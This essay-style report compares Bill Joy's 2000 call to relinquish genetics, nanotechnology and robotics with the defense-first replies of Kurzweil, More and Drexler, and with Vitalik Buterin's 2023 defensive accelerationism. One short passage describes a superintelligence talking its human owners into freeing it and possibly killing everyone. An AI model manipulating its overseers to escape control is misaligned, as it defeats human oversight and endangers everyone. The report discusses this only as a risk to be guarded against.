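# Defense instead of restraint: the futurists of 2000 and defensive accelerationism since 2023

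## The debates of 2000 and 2023

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a philosophy of technology that Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in November 2023. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, and to discourage technologies that make attack easier. Several futurists had taken a similar position after the computer scientist Bill Joy called on researchers in 2000 to give up work on the most dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom) and robotics. They replied that better defenses and a few narrow prohibitions would be safer than abandoning whole fields. Their position never had a common name, so this report calls it "the defense-first position", though the people who held it disagreed on a good deal.

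### Joy's essay and the replies of 2000

Joy was an unlikely critic of technology. He was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and he had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which people gain near immortality by merging with machines. The passage that troubled Joy most described a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions until it depends on them too much to switch them off. Joy then discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but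 still found some merit in the reasoning.

Joy began thinking about nanotechnology again the following summer, when a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Until then he had believed that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. On 2 October 1999 he spoke on the ethics of the new technologies at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Academy's *Bulletin* printed his remarks in 2000, and he expanded them into the cover story of *Wired*'s April 2000 issue, which was on sale by mid-March. In a mailing-list exchange of 13 March, *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), one futurist pointed out how closely Joy's warnings matched older ones by Eric Drexler.

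Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR, and he counted artificial intelligence as part of robotics. One example of a GNR danger, which he took from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, is a new contagious disease that one embittered biologist designs and releases. Joy thought this kind of danger was new because the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century were hard to make. A nuclear bomb required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to require large-scale activity. Governments ran most of this work in their own laboratories. Companies were developing the GNR technologies for profit, and Joy expected that a small group, or one person, would before long be able to do enormous harm with knowledge alone, without a large facility or rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled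 mass destruction".

Joy considered such knowledge so dangerous because it could be used to create things that copy themselves, as computer viruses do. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas a single replicating machine can become many. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years, where runaway copying was a nuisance that at worst took down a machine or a network. He expected much worse in the physical world, and saw the same risk in all three fields. An engineered germ could spread from person to person. Tiny machines that feed on living matter could multiply until they had destroyed the biosphere, a scenario that nanotechnologists called "gray goo". Joy thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, and that it would be only a small step from there to a robot species that builds improved copies of itself.

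Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up research on a technology because it is too dangerous. His example was the United States, which stopped developing biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. American officials had concluded that such weapons would take great effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy. Joy regarded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as that decision written into treaties, and he wanted something similar for GNR.

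Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be difficult. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary companies, both online and at physical sites. He foresaw a verification regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", with new protections for intellectual property to make the openness acceptable. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even when doing so would seriously harm them. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy. He had considered building defensive shields instead but rejected them because they would arrive too late and would themselves be too dangerous.

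Joy was less clear about how much he wanted to give up than his critics made it sound. He wrote of limiting "the technologies that are too dangerous" and relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies, and he thought rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he listed no experiments or designs to forbid, and he spoke of limiting the pursuit of knowledge itself, which goes well beyond banning a weapon. His opponents took him to mean giving up entire fields, and much of the quarrel was about that reading.

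The earliest source of their ideas was *Engines of Creation*, which Drexler published in 1986, fourteen years before Joy's essay. Drexler did more than anyone to popularize nanotechnology. His book described its promise but also had a long section on its dangers, including self-replicators that could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He proposed a standing defense against them, the active shield, and then started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. Joy had read the book in the 1980s and had spoken at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in 1989. When he reread Drexler before writing his essay, he found some of the safeguards naive. To that extent, his essay was already a response to the defense-first position when its supporters replied to him.

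The philosopher Max More published his reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), on 7 May for the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, including aging and death. More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", complained that Joy had ignored years of planning at Foresight, and urged open societies to speed up their defenses. Eleven days later he sent the argument to the media in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000).

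Kurzweil's rebuttal, *Promise and Peril* (2000), appeared in the trade magazine *Interactive Week* on 23 October, but More had already credited him in May with the objection that the world would never agree to stop. Kurzweil was much closer to Joy than More was. He shared Joy's fears, said he had helped to prompt them, and reported that he often defended Joy against skeptics who thought the technologies impossible. He saw their dispute as one about "the granularity of relinquishment". He would give up particular designs within nanotechnology but not the whole field, and he cited a proposed Foresight guideline under which nanotechnologists would build no physical device able to copy itself in a natural environment. More also accepted this fine-grained relinquishment, as a voluntary measure that careless or hostile developers would ignore.

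More called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and left it out of his reply. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected it to be the first of the three dangers to arrive. He warned that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also commented on Joy. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, a mailing-list post of about 2001, he judged the threats Joy described "more or less real" and Joy's remedies unworkable. By 2023 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Yudkowsky was among the best-known people calling for a halt to advanced AI.

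### Andreessen, e/acc and the fear of AI catastrophe

The people on the two sides of the 2023 dispute were already angry with one another when it began. One side was effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that formed online in 2022 around "Beff Jezos", a pseudonymous account run by the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its members want faster technological progress, including in AI, without favoring defensive technologies. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists).

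The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the most widely read statement of this outlook, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023) declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He listed "existential risk", the usual term for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, among the names of what he called a demoralization campaign against technology. He also drew on the older debate, naming Kurzweil as one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with Beff Jezos, and defining accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward so that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true. The manifesto does not mention Kurzweil's support for regulators, surveillance and selective bans.

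Researchers and activists on the other side feared that AI would end in catastrophe. They most feared superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Buterin asked his readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free, and a superintelligence might persuade its human owners in much the same way. Many in this camp wanted AI companies to stop or pause, and some wanted a single international body to take charge of the most advanced work. In November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to leave en masse. The firing renewed the argument over whether OpenAI was moving too fast.

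Buterin, who at 19 created the world's second-most-valuable blockchain (Fortune, 2023), published the 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism* on 27 November, ten days after the firing. Fortune described it as a response to Andreessen, but Buterin (2023) was writing to both camps, not only to Andreessen's. He had also consulted both, and in his acknowledgments he thanked Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

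Buterin agreed with the accelerationists that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he thought markets alone would not always steer technology in the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering, he argued, because governments agreed to protect it, which the market would not have done by itself. He also agreed with people who feared AI far more than Andreessen had. He saw AI as a new type of mind that might overtake the human one, and he took seriously the possibility that a superintelligence would kill everyone. But he objected that many plans for preventing this gave a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it would behave well.

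Buterin wanted each camp to recognize itself in d/acc. He described it to members of e/acc as a more selective subspecies of e/acc. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and worry about AI is common among them. For them, he wrote, d/acc is a new brand for differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Two days later, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gave a sympathetic first reading in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). He thought that Buterin had joined many ideas "often thought to be in tension".

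### The four meanings of "d" and the four fields of defense

Buterin let the "d" stand for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Defense comes first, and the idea builds on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect, in a given field and with given technology. His example is Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult. A country that is easy to defend can leave power with its cantons and settle major questions by referendum. He argued that geography favored conquerors on the open Eurasian steppe. New technology can also shift the balance, and Buterin wanted engineers to shift it toward the defender.

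The other three words qualify that aim. Decentralization means that people should be able to protect themselves without relying on a large central actor, as they can when local manufacturers are free to make a vaccine from a published recipe. Democracy covers tools that help a group make decisions together, such as pol.is, software that finds points of agreement between opposing factions. Buterin conceded that filing such tools under defense was something of a stretch, and he suggested "democracy acceleration" for them. Differential means that developers should advance some technologies faster than others, which is where d/acc differs most plainly from e/acc.

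He sorted defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and divided each in two.

| Field | What needs protection | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Lives, infrastructure and supplies | Ways of living that do not depend on long supply chains; satellite internet |
| Biological | Health, against natural and engineered disease | Air filtering, early detection of epidemics, quickly made vaccines |
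| Cyber | Computers, accounts and private data | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | People's judgment of what is true | Crowd-sourced fact-checking, prediction markets, scam warnings |

Buterin divided the world of atoms by scale, and he expected nanotechnology to join biology at the small end eventually. He divided the world of bits by whether reasonable people can agree who the attacker is. Everyone can see that a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is in the wrong, so protecting against the thief is cyber defense. A misleading political post is harder to judge, and Buterin called tools that help people in such cases information defense. Superintelligence has no row of its own. Buterin turned to it only after covering all four fields, when he called it the elephant in the room and admitted that nothing he had proposed until then dealt with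 it.

His follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), restated the idea, reviewed a year of progress and addressed the criticism he had found most compelling, that powerful AI might arrive before the defenses did. For that case he added two restraints on AI, legal liability and a soft pause that would cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years.

Comparing the two debates raises three questions. The first is what d/acc inherited from the earlier one. Buterin's 2023 essay does not mention Joy, Kurzweil, More or Drexler, and he traced his central idea to effective altruist writing, so any resemblance could be indirect influence or coincidence. The second is what changed about AI. In 2000 it was one of three dangers, and the last to arrive in Kurzweil's account, but by 2023 it had become the threat that Buterin set apart from all others. The third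 is what supporters of d/acc can learn from the failures of the older position, now that a quarter of a century has passed since Joy and his critics made their predictions.

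## The case for defense over giving up a technology

Kurzweil, More and Buterin all argued that people should answer a dangerous technology by building defenses and not by abandoning the field. None of them wrote the argument out in steps, but each relied on some version of four premises:

1. The knowledge that makes a technology useful also makes it dangerous.
2. A broad ban would prevent a great deal of good, and governments could enforce it only by coercion.
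3. People who break the ban get ahead of people who keep it, and they are the least responsible people to have the technology.
4. Defenders can use the same knowledge to build protection in time.

Premises 1 to 3 are objections to a ban and give no reason to expect safety without one. If premise 4 is false, Joy's opponents have shown only that a ban would fail, and the alternatives might fail too.

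### One body of knowledge with two uses

To argue that technology's benefits and dangers are linked, Kurzweil quoted a passage by Kaczynski that describes modern technology as a single system. It says that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so nobody can throw out the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. Kurzweil named Kaczynski only after the quotation, a device that had unsettled Joy when Kurzweil used it in his book. He agreed with Kaczynski that the good and bad parts are entangled, but disagreed about whether technology does more harm than good. His main example was nanotechnology. He thought it resulted from a trend toward smaller parts throughout engineering, pursued by many projects with different goals, so there was no central program to cancel.

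Buterin makes a weaker claim about the link between technologies, which More took for granted. In *My techno-optimism* he warned that slowing down even one sector is risky because the sectors depend on one another. But he also thinks people can sort technologies by whether they help attackers or defenders, which would be impossible if the technologies were completely entangled. He regards nuclear weapons as favoring attack and nuclear power as neutral, although both rest on the same physics. He admits that some technologies help both attackers and defenders and that their roles may change over time.

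Joy did not dispute any of this. He wrote that in each of his three fields "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and danger. He saw this as a reason to set limits early, before the last step came as a surprise.

Taken literally, the premise that good technology cannot be separated from bad conflicts with its supporters' own proposals. Kurzweil wanted to forgo certain self-replicating designs and keep the rest of nanotechnology, which requires separating them. The premise makes more sense as a claim about knowledge than about products. A chemist who understands pesticides also understands a good deal about nerve gas, but a factory manager still decides which of them to make. Read that way, the premise is hard to deny, and it counts against bans on whole fields but not against bans on particular designs.

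### What a ban would cost

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all work on bioengineered treatments was over because somebody might misuse the science. Biotechnology had already given patients human insulin and better treatments for AIDS. He reminded readers that nearly everyone had lived close to disaster a couple of centuries earlier, and that many people still did. He also argued that a company or country that gave up technological progress would be committing "economic suicide".

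In his reply for the Extropy Institute, More wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and that he saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called aging and death a "serial extinction" that people excuse because it has always been with them, and he complained that crowds protest against modified crops but never march for research into aging. Unlike Joy, he valued the search for knowledge and the overcoming of human limits above mere survival, so he would not necessarily have chosen relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival. Kurzweil and Buterin do not make this argument about values.

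Buterin's evidence in *My techno-optimism* is a century of rising life expectancy. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips on his chart, but improvements in food, sanitation and medicine outweigh them all. He thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious and cites delays in approving Covid tests and vaccines. He also warns that fear of progress has led to cruelty. He traces China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India to the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, which held that a growing population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources.

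More and Buterin argued that giving up a technology would require coercion. More called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and said that enforcing it would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Buterin wrote that someone will eventually create a superintelligence unless a world government is powerful enough to find and stop every small group with a few laptops and graphics chips. Kurzweil did not make this argument against Joy, and he counted computer-assisted police surveillance among the protections he favored.

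How much the harm from delay matters depends on how long the delay lasts. More compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief might mean losing eternal happiness. He thought Joy had biased the argument by assuming that relinquishment would work and require little sacrifice. A rough calculation can test that objection. Let *p* be the probability of extinction without a ban and *q* the probability with one. Let *N* be the number of people alive and *C* the number who die because of the delay. Then the ban saves lives on balance if (*p* − *q*) × *N* is greater than *C*.

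In 2000 about six billion people were alive, and somewhat more than 50 million died each year. Suppose, very generously to More, that a ten-year ban would have caused every death in that decade. It would still have saved as many lives as it took, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by eight or nine percentage points. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put that risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". If the risk was that high, a ten-year ban that worked would have been justified, even without counting future generations.

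But Joy's relinquishment had no end date. If the forbidden research would have cured aging, a permanent ban would eventually lead to the deaths of everyone then alive, the same people extinction would kill. The harm caused by delay is therefore a strong argument against giving up a technology permanently but a weak one against a pause. To reject both, More also had to claim that a ban would not reduce the danger at all. He did, putting the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero and predicting that a partial ban would make disaster more likely.

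Buterin does not weigh the drawbacks of delay consistently either. In all nine of his small online polls about technology too dangerous to release freely, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly. At first he took this as a sign that people forget the drawbacks of delay. Later in the same essay, discussing superintelligence, he asked whether an outright ban on the most advanced AI research might win more support than licensing a few developers.

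### The precedent of biological weapons

Joy's best evidence that giving up a technology can work was the American renunciation of biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. Joy hoped this could grow into "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies", and he wanted nuclear weapons to come next. The case suggests that giving up a technology need not involve coercion or require great sacrifice, since the United States stopped voluntarily and American biologists carried on with nearly everything else they were doing.

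The obvious counterexample is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The convention had no inspectors who might have caught the violations. Joy did not mention this history, although it was public knowledge by 2000. Kurzweil and More did not mention it in their replies either, though it would have supported their case.

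The Soviet program shows that a treaty without verification may not restrain even a government that has signed it. If a superpower could hide a program with thousands of employees for about two decades, inspectors would have little hope of finding Joy's lone biologist. But the fear of creating something that others could copy was a good reason for the United States to stop its own program, whatever the Soviet Union did. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never gained a military advantage from its lead.

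The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but allows microbiology research, so it is a precedent for fine-grained relinquishment, giving up dangerous uses of a technology while keeping the rest, which Kurzweil already accepted. Joy had no example of countries giving up an entire field that was making people healthier and richer.

### Who gets ahead when others stop

Kurzweil predicted that a broad ban would push research underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it. He argued that responsible scientists would obey the ban, leaving terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". More thought it absurd to expect agreement from six billion people, many of whom badly needed what the technologies offered. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though those weapons are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He compared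 giving up a technology unilaterally to unilateral disarmament and hoped that Joy would not become a Neville Chamberlain of technology. More concluded that open societies had to develop the most advanced technology first.

Buterin made the same point about cheating in *d/acc: one year later*. He wrote that outside a totalitarian world, standing still is unstable, because the advantage goes to whoever cheats most while plausibly denying it. More saw the danger coming from terrorists and others outside the open societies, but Buterin suspects that the people who write and enforce the rules may be among the least responsible. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rules they pass. He also thinks government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid pandemic, whose origin is still in dispute.

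Kurzweil's prediction that banned research would continue "unimpeded" is too strong. He described new technologies as "roads paved with gold", and a ban would remove most of the profit, because an underground laboratory cannot sell its products openly or recruit freely. Joy noticed that companies were pursuing GNR for profit and were not under pressure from a wartime enemy, as the Manhattan Project had been, so he had some reason to think a ban would slow everyone down. But he also believed that knowledge alone would soon be enough for mass destruction, and he acknowledged that ideas cannot be taken back once they are known. If one person can do the damage with what is already published, slowing the laboratories down does not help much.

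More and Buterin read the history of nuclear weapons in opposite ways. More, writing two years after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, counted the effort to stop their spread as a failure. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin called non-proliferation a success so far and cited it, along with Europe's healthier food, as evidence that slowing down can work in some contexts. Buterin's reading has held up better, because only North Korea has joined the nuclear powers since 2000, bringing the total to nine.

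This is a real concession, but it is hard to say how far it extends beyond nuclear weapons, which require rare materials that inspectors can track. Even nuclear restraint failed at first. In 1946 the United Nations considered the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology but never adopted it, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy himself told this story as a warning that an arms race is very hard to end once it has begun, and he feared one over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR).

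Buterin says that strategies of slowing down "cannot work forever". For AI, his reason is that hardware keeps improving. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now, so a limit on large computers would lose its effect. He therefore sees restraint as a way to gain time for building defenses, whereas More treated Joy's proposal and his own as alternatives.

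### Joy's objections to shields

In the 1980s, when Joy explained nanotechnology to people who had never heard of it, he liked to ask them, as homework, to design a vampire with it and, for extra credit, an antidote. By 2000 he no longer thought anyone could count on having an antidote.

His opponents were more confident. Max More called for work on defenses against nanotechnology, faster ways to decode and disable engineered pathogens, and means of limiting a runaway AI. Kurzweil expected society to develop an "immune" response to each new technology, as it had to computer viruses. People had once feared that these viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage now came to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers. He granted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this helped his case, since people would work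 far harder against something lethal. Working harder does not guarantee success, however. Computer users could survive a bad virus and improve their defenses before the next one, which people might not be able to do with a lethal threat.

Joy objected that shields would come too late and be as dangerous as the threat. He supported both objections by comparing such shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to protect the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the project, thought that local defenses might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but he dismissed a national shield as nonsense. He added that a total defense might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology would also produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy feared a similar danger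 from Drexler's active shield, which might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system can attack its own body. He then extended both objections to genetics and robotics in two sentences, without further examples.

The comparison with missiles overlooks that an imperfect defense can be enough against a germ, at least one that does not change quickly to get around it. A missile shield has to be almost perfect, because a country is in ruins if even a few percent of several thousand nuclear warheads get through. A germ or other self-replicator can multiply from a single escaped copy, but defenders only have to ensure that each copy leaves, on average, fewer than one successor. If every sick person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent more than two thirds of those infections will make the outbreak shrink. Buterin relies on this in *d/acc: one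 year later*, where he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings filter their air well and 60 percent of people follow simple precautions.

Joy's claim that shields are as dangerous as the threat is most convincing for defenses that replicate themselves, like the active shield, or that require researchers to build the weapon in order to study it. It is not convincing for air filters, which cannot be used to start a plague. The objection applies to More's position because he wanted to speed up the disputed technologies themselves while concentrating on protection. Buterin looks for tools that work better for protecting people than for harming them, and many of these do not depend on the dangerous knowledge. He has in effect given up part of the fourth premise to answer Joy's objection.

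Such tools might still not be ready in time. Joy expected the key breakthrough in nanotechnology within about 20 years and warned that self-replication might arrive suddenly. Neither the nanomachines he feared nor the shields against them exist today, so that part of the argument remains unsettled.

### Repairs that need survivors

Buterin has a historical reason for optimism about defenses. In *My techno-optimism* he wrote that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it. His examples are mostly environmental. London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century than during the deadly Great Smog of 1952, but it has improved enormously since. On visits to China he saw heavy smog in 2014 and much cleaner air by 2020. He insists that none of this was automatic. Solar panels, for instance, became cheap because decades of climate concern led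 engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

Some of these repairs included bans. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protected the ozone layer by phasing out a class of chemicals, and manufacturers kept selling refrigerators that used substitutes. Buterin can fairly count this as a success for deliberate action, but supporters of fine-grained relinquishment can claim it too. Joy gave examples of repairs that caused new problems. Antibiotics saved people from infections, but their overuse produced resistant bacteria. Efforts to eliminate malarial mosquitoes with DDT left mosquitoes that could tolerate it.

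A more serious objection is that the pattern assumes people survive each danger. Londoners could breathe bad air for generations and then pass laws against it, but nobody can write version N+1 if version N has killed everyone. Humanity must have survived every past danger for anyone to list them, even if it survived only by luck, so the list gives almost no evidence about the chance of extinction. Joy quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations on many planets facing the same test, where some limit what they do and survive while others perish.

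Buterin accepts the objection for AI. He expects that even a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would leave "islands of civilization" to rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no one alive, even on Mars. Joy would have extended the exception to nanotechnology, because he thought runaway nanomachines could destroy the whole biosphere. How reassuring the pattern is therefore depends on how bad the worst case is in each field. In biology it is somewhat reassuring if Buterin is right that some people would survive, though millions might die before the repair came.

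### The premises that carried over

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed, and his case was nearly the same as in 2000. He found "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague a criterion and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind those who did not. He also did not want to hold up research in medicine, education and renewable energy, and he asked for a more tailored approach.

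More's view had not changed much either, at least as his critics described it. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that More's recent article on AI risk left people only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry toward its benefits. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that some participants in a later debate, which included More and Yudkowsky, called the failure to build AI an existential risk. That is close to More's old complaint about serial extinction.

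Buterin's premises about the losses from a ban and the advantage of cheating on it are much the same as More's. He has to treat benefits and dangers as less tightly linked than More did, because otherwise he could not favor some technologies over others. He differs most from More on whether defenses will be ready in time. Critics had told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, and in *d/acc: one year later* he did not insist that defenses would be ready by then. He defended his proposed soft pause by arguing that one year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

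## Choosing which technologies come first, and paying for them

A defense can't save people who die before it arrives, so anyone who prefers defenses to bans has to say what will make the defenses arrive in time. Kurzweil and Buterin gave different answers. Kurzweil, in an article for *CIO* magazine that the Foresight Institute excerpted, predicted that "our defensive technologies and knowledge will grow along with the dangers". Buterin argued in *My techno-optimism* that the pursuit of profit would not automatically lead to the right technologies, so people have to choose them.

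### A forecast and a choice

Kurzweil thought that future dangers look alarming because people imagine them striking today's unprepared world, but in the same article he called the development of defenses a race and said there was no alternative. He wanted little steering by governments. He preferred an open system of small steps, each "subject to market acceptance", and expected that strict regulation and secret government programs would let the dangerous uses win out. He made at least one exception. In October 2005, after scientists had published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, he and Joy called in the *New York Times* for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses.

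In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a response to Andreessen, the economics writer Noah Smith distinguished passive optimists, who expect technology to keep improving life whatever people do, from active ones, who think the improvement depends on their efforts. Kurzweil was passive in his forecast but active in his advice, while Buterin is active in both. Buterin explained the difference to the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours in 2024 by describing a cartoon he had adapted. In the accelerationist's version, a traveler stands on a single road with a bear behind him and a bright castle ahead, so all he has to do is run. Buterin kept the bear but added a second road that leads to a dark castle.

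Kurzweil forecasts how much defense there will be but says little about when it will arrive, so he could be right and people could still be left unprotected. Defenses against influenza have improved enormously since the 1918 pandemic, but too late for the tens of millions of people it killed.

### Differential technology development

Drexler stood somewhere between the two. Like Kurzweil, he thought powerful technologies were coming in any case. According to the Foresight Institute's history of its own work, he argued that commercial and military competition would produce them, and that local bans would only drive them underground or offshore. But he did not trust that they would develop in a safe order under competition. He planned the order in advance in "Strategies and Survival", a chapter of *Engines of Creation*. Researchers would confine risky experiments to sealed laboratories. The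 first widely available assemblers, his name for molecular machines that build things atom by atom, would make only approved products. Their developers would then build active shields before anyone else had replicators without such limits, so the plan works only if the cautious developers are ahead of the careless ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial value, but he thought people could influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps which comes first. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the helpful ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology that meant developing vaccines, drugs and sensors ahead of new weapons. In nanotechnology it meant having working defenses before many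 independent powers had the means of attack. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people manage the other dangers and would shorten the wait for defenses against nanomachines. Two decades later, Buterin applied the same principle but counted superintelligence among the technologies to slow.

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford and several colleagues proposed the idea as a principle for governments and research funders, calling it differential technology development. They distinguished defensive, safety and substitute technologies, and climate change offers an example of each. A sea wall is defensive, because it limits the harm that reaches people. Equipment that captures carbon at a coal plant is a safety technology, because it makes the plant less harmful. A solar farm is a substitute technology, because it can replace the plant.

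Differential technology development therefore requires protective technologies to be in use, not merely invented, before the dangerous ones. A made-up case shows why relative timing matters more than speed. Suppose a new weapon is ten years away and adequate protection is fourteen years away, six for research and eight for manufacturing and installing equipment. People would be exposed for four years. If every laboratory doubled its speed, the weapon would arrive in five years but the protection would still take eleven, because manufacturing and installation would take as long as before. The exposure would grow to six years. If only the defenders doubled their speed, the protection would arrive one year after the weapon, and delaying the weapon by a year would close that gap.

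This is a good argument for d/acc over e/acc, but it depends on defenses taking longer to deploy than attacks. If research were the only source of delay on both sides, doubling everyone's speed would cut the exposure from four years to two, and the accelerationists would have a valid argument.

Buterin requires that the protection not concentrate power, a condition the older definitions lack. Drexler's plan would have trouble meeting it, since it gives the leading developers a period in which only they have the full technology. Buterin also draws on more of Sandbrink's scheme than its defensive part. He wants developers to build AI tools that extend human thinking instead of AI that acts on its own, which amounts to offering a substitute.

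### What Buterin inherited

Buterin has publicly confirmed only the last link in this chain, by recommending the 2022 paper in *My techno-optimism*. The earlier links run through a small group of people who knew one another. Bostrom presented his ideas at a Foresight gathering in 2001, and in the published paper he thanked Joy for discussions and the economist Robin Hanson for comments. Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's coauthors, had written a paper with Drexler in 2018. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Eric Drexler* lists that paper and a report on superintelligence that Drexler wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler's idea could easily have reached Buterin by this route without Drexler's name attached.

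Buterin named other forerunners in *d/acc* (2025). He took the word "empowerment" from the Pirate Parties, which campaigned in Europe in the late 2000s. He also cited the writer Stewart Brand on giving people access to tools, John Stuart Mill on education as a companion to liberty, and the designer Buckminster Fuller on letting everyone take part in solving the world's problems. These are forerunners of the decentralized and democratic parts of d/acc, and none has much to do with protection from dangerous inventions. He named nobody from the debate of 2000 as a forerunner of the defensive part. His hope that people will eventually merge with their machines sounds a lot like Kurzweil's. He called that path "far from original to me" but did not say whose it was.

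The history of cryptocurrency gives firmer evidence. Several people who worked out its principles in the 1990s, including Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, were cypherpunks, activists who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. They also posted on the Extropians mailing list, where admirers of More's philosophy argued about the future. Buterin discussed Dai's and Finney's designs for digital money in his original description of Ethereum and named units of its currency the wei, the szabo and the finney. This circle clearly influenced Buterin, but the influence that can be shown concerns money and contracts.

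In August 1999 a member of the same list asked what Drexler's active shields were. Robert Bradbury replied in *Re: Active Shield Concepts*, noting that he had not read Drexler's book in a while. He described a soft fabric that becomes as strong as steel when something sharp presses on it, and a swarm of nanomachines that flies close to the body. The personal protection he described is closer to d/acc than Drexler's standing network is, though nothing suggests that Buterin saw the post.

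The Foresight Institute connects the two periods through its staff and authors. Mark Miller, who wrote with Drexler in 1988 about markets inside computer systems, later wrote a book for Foresight with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson. Peterson had founded the institute with Drexler. The chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* uses the phrase "Multipolar Active Shields", meaning shields for a world with many centers of power. The previous chapter deals with commerce based on cryptography, so the book combines Drexler's term "active shields" with the values of cryptocurrency, independently of Buterin.

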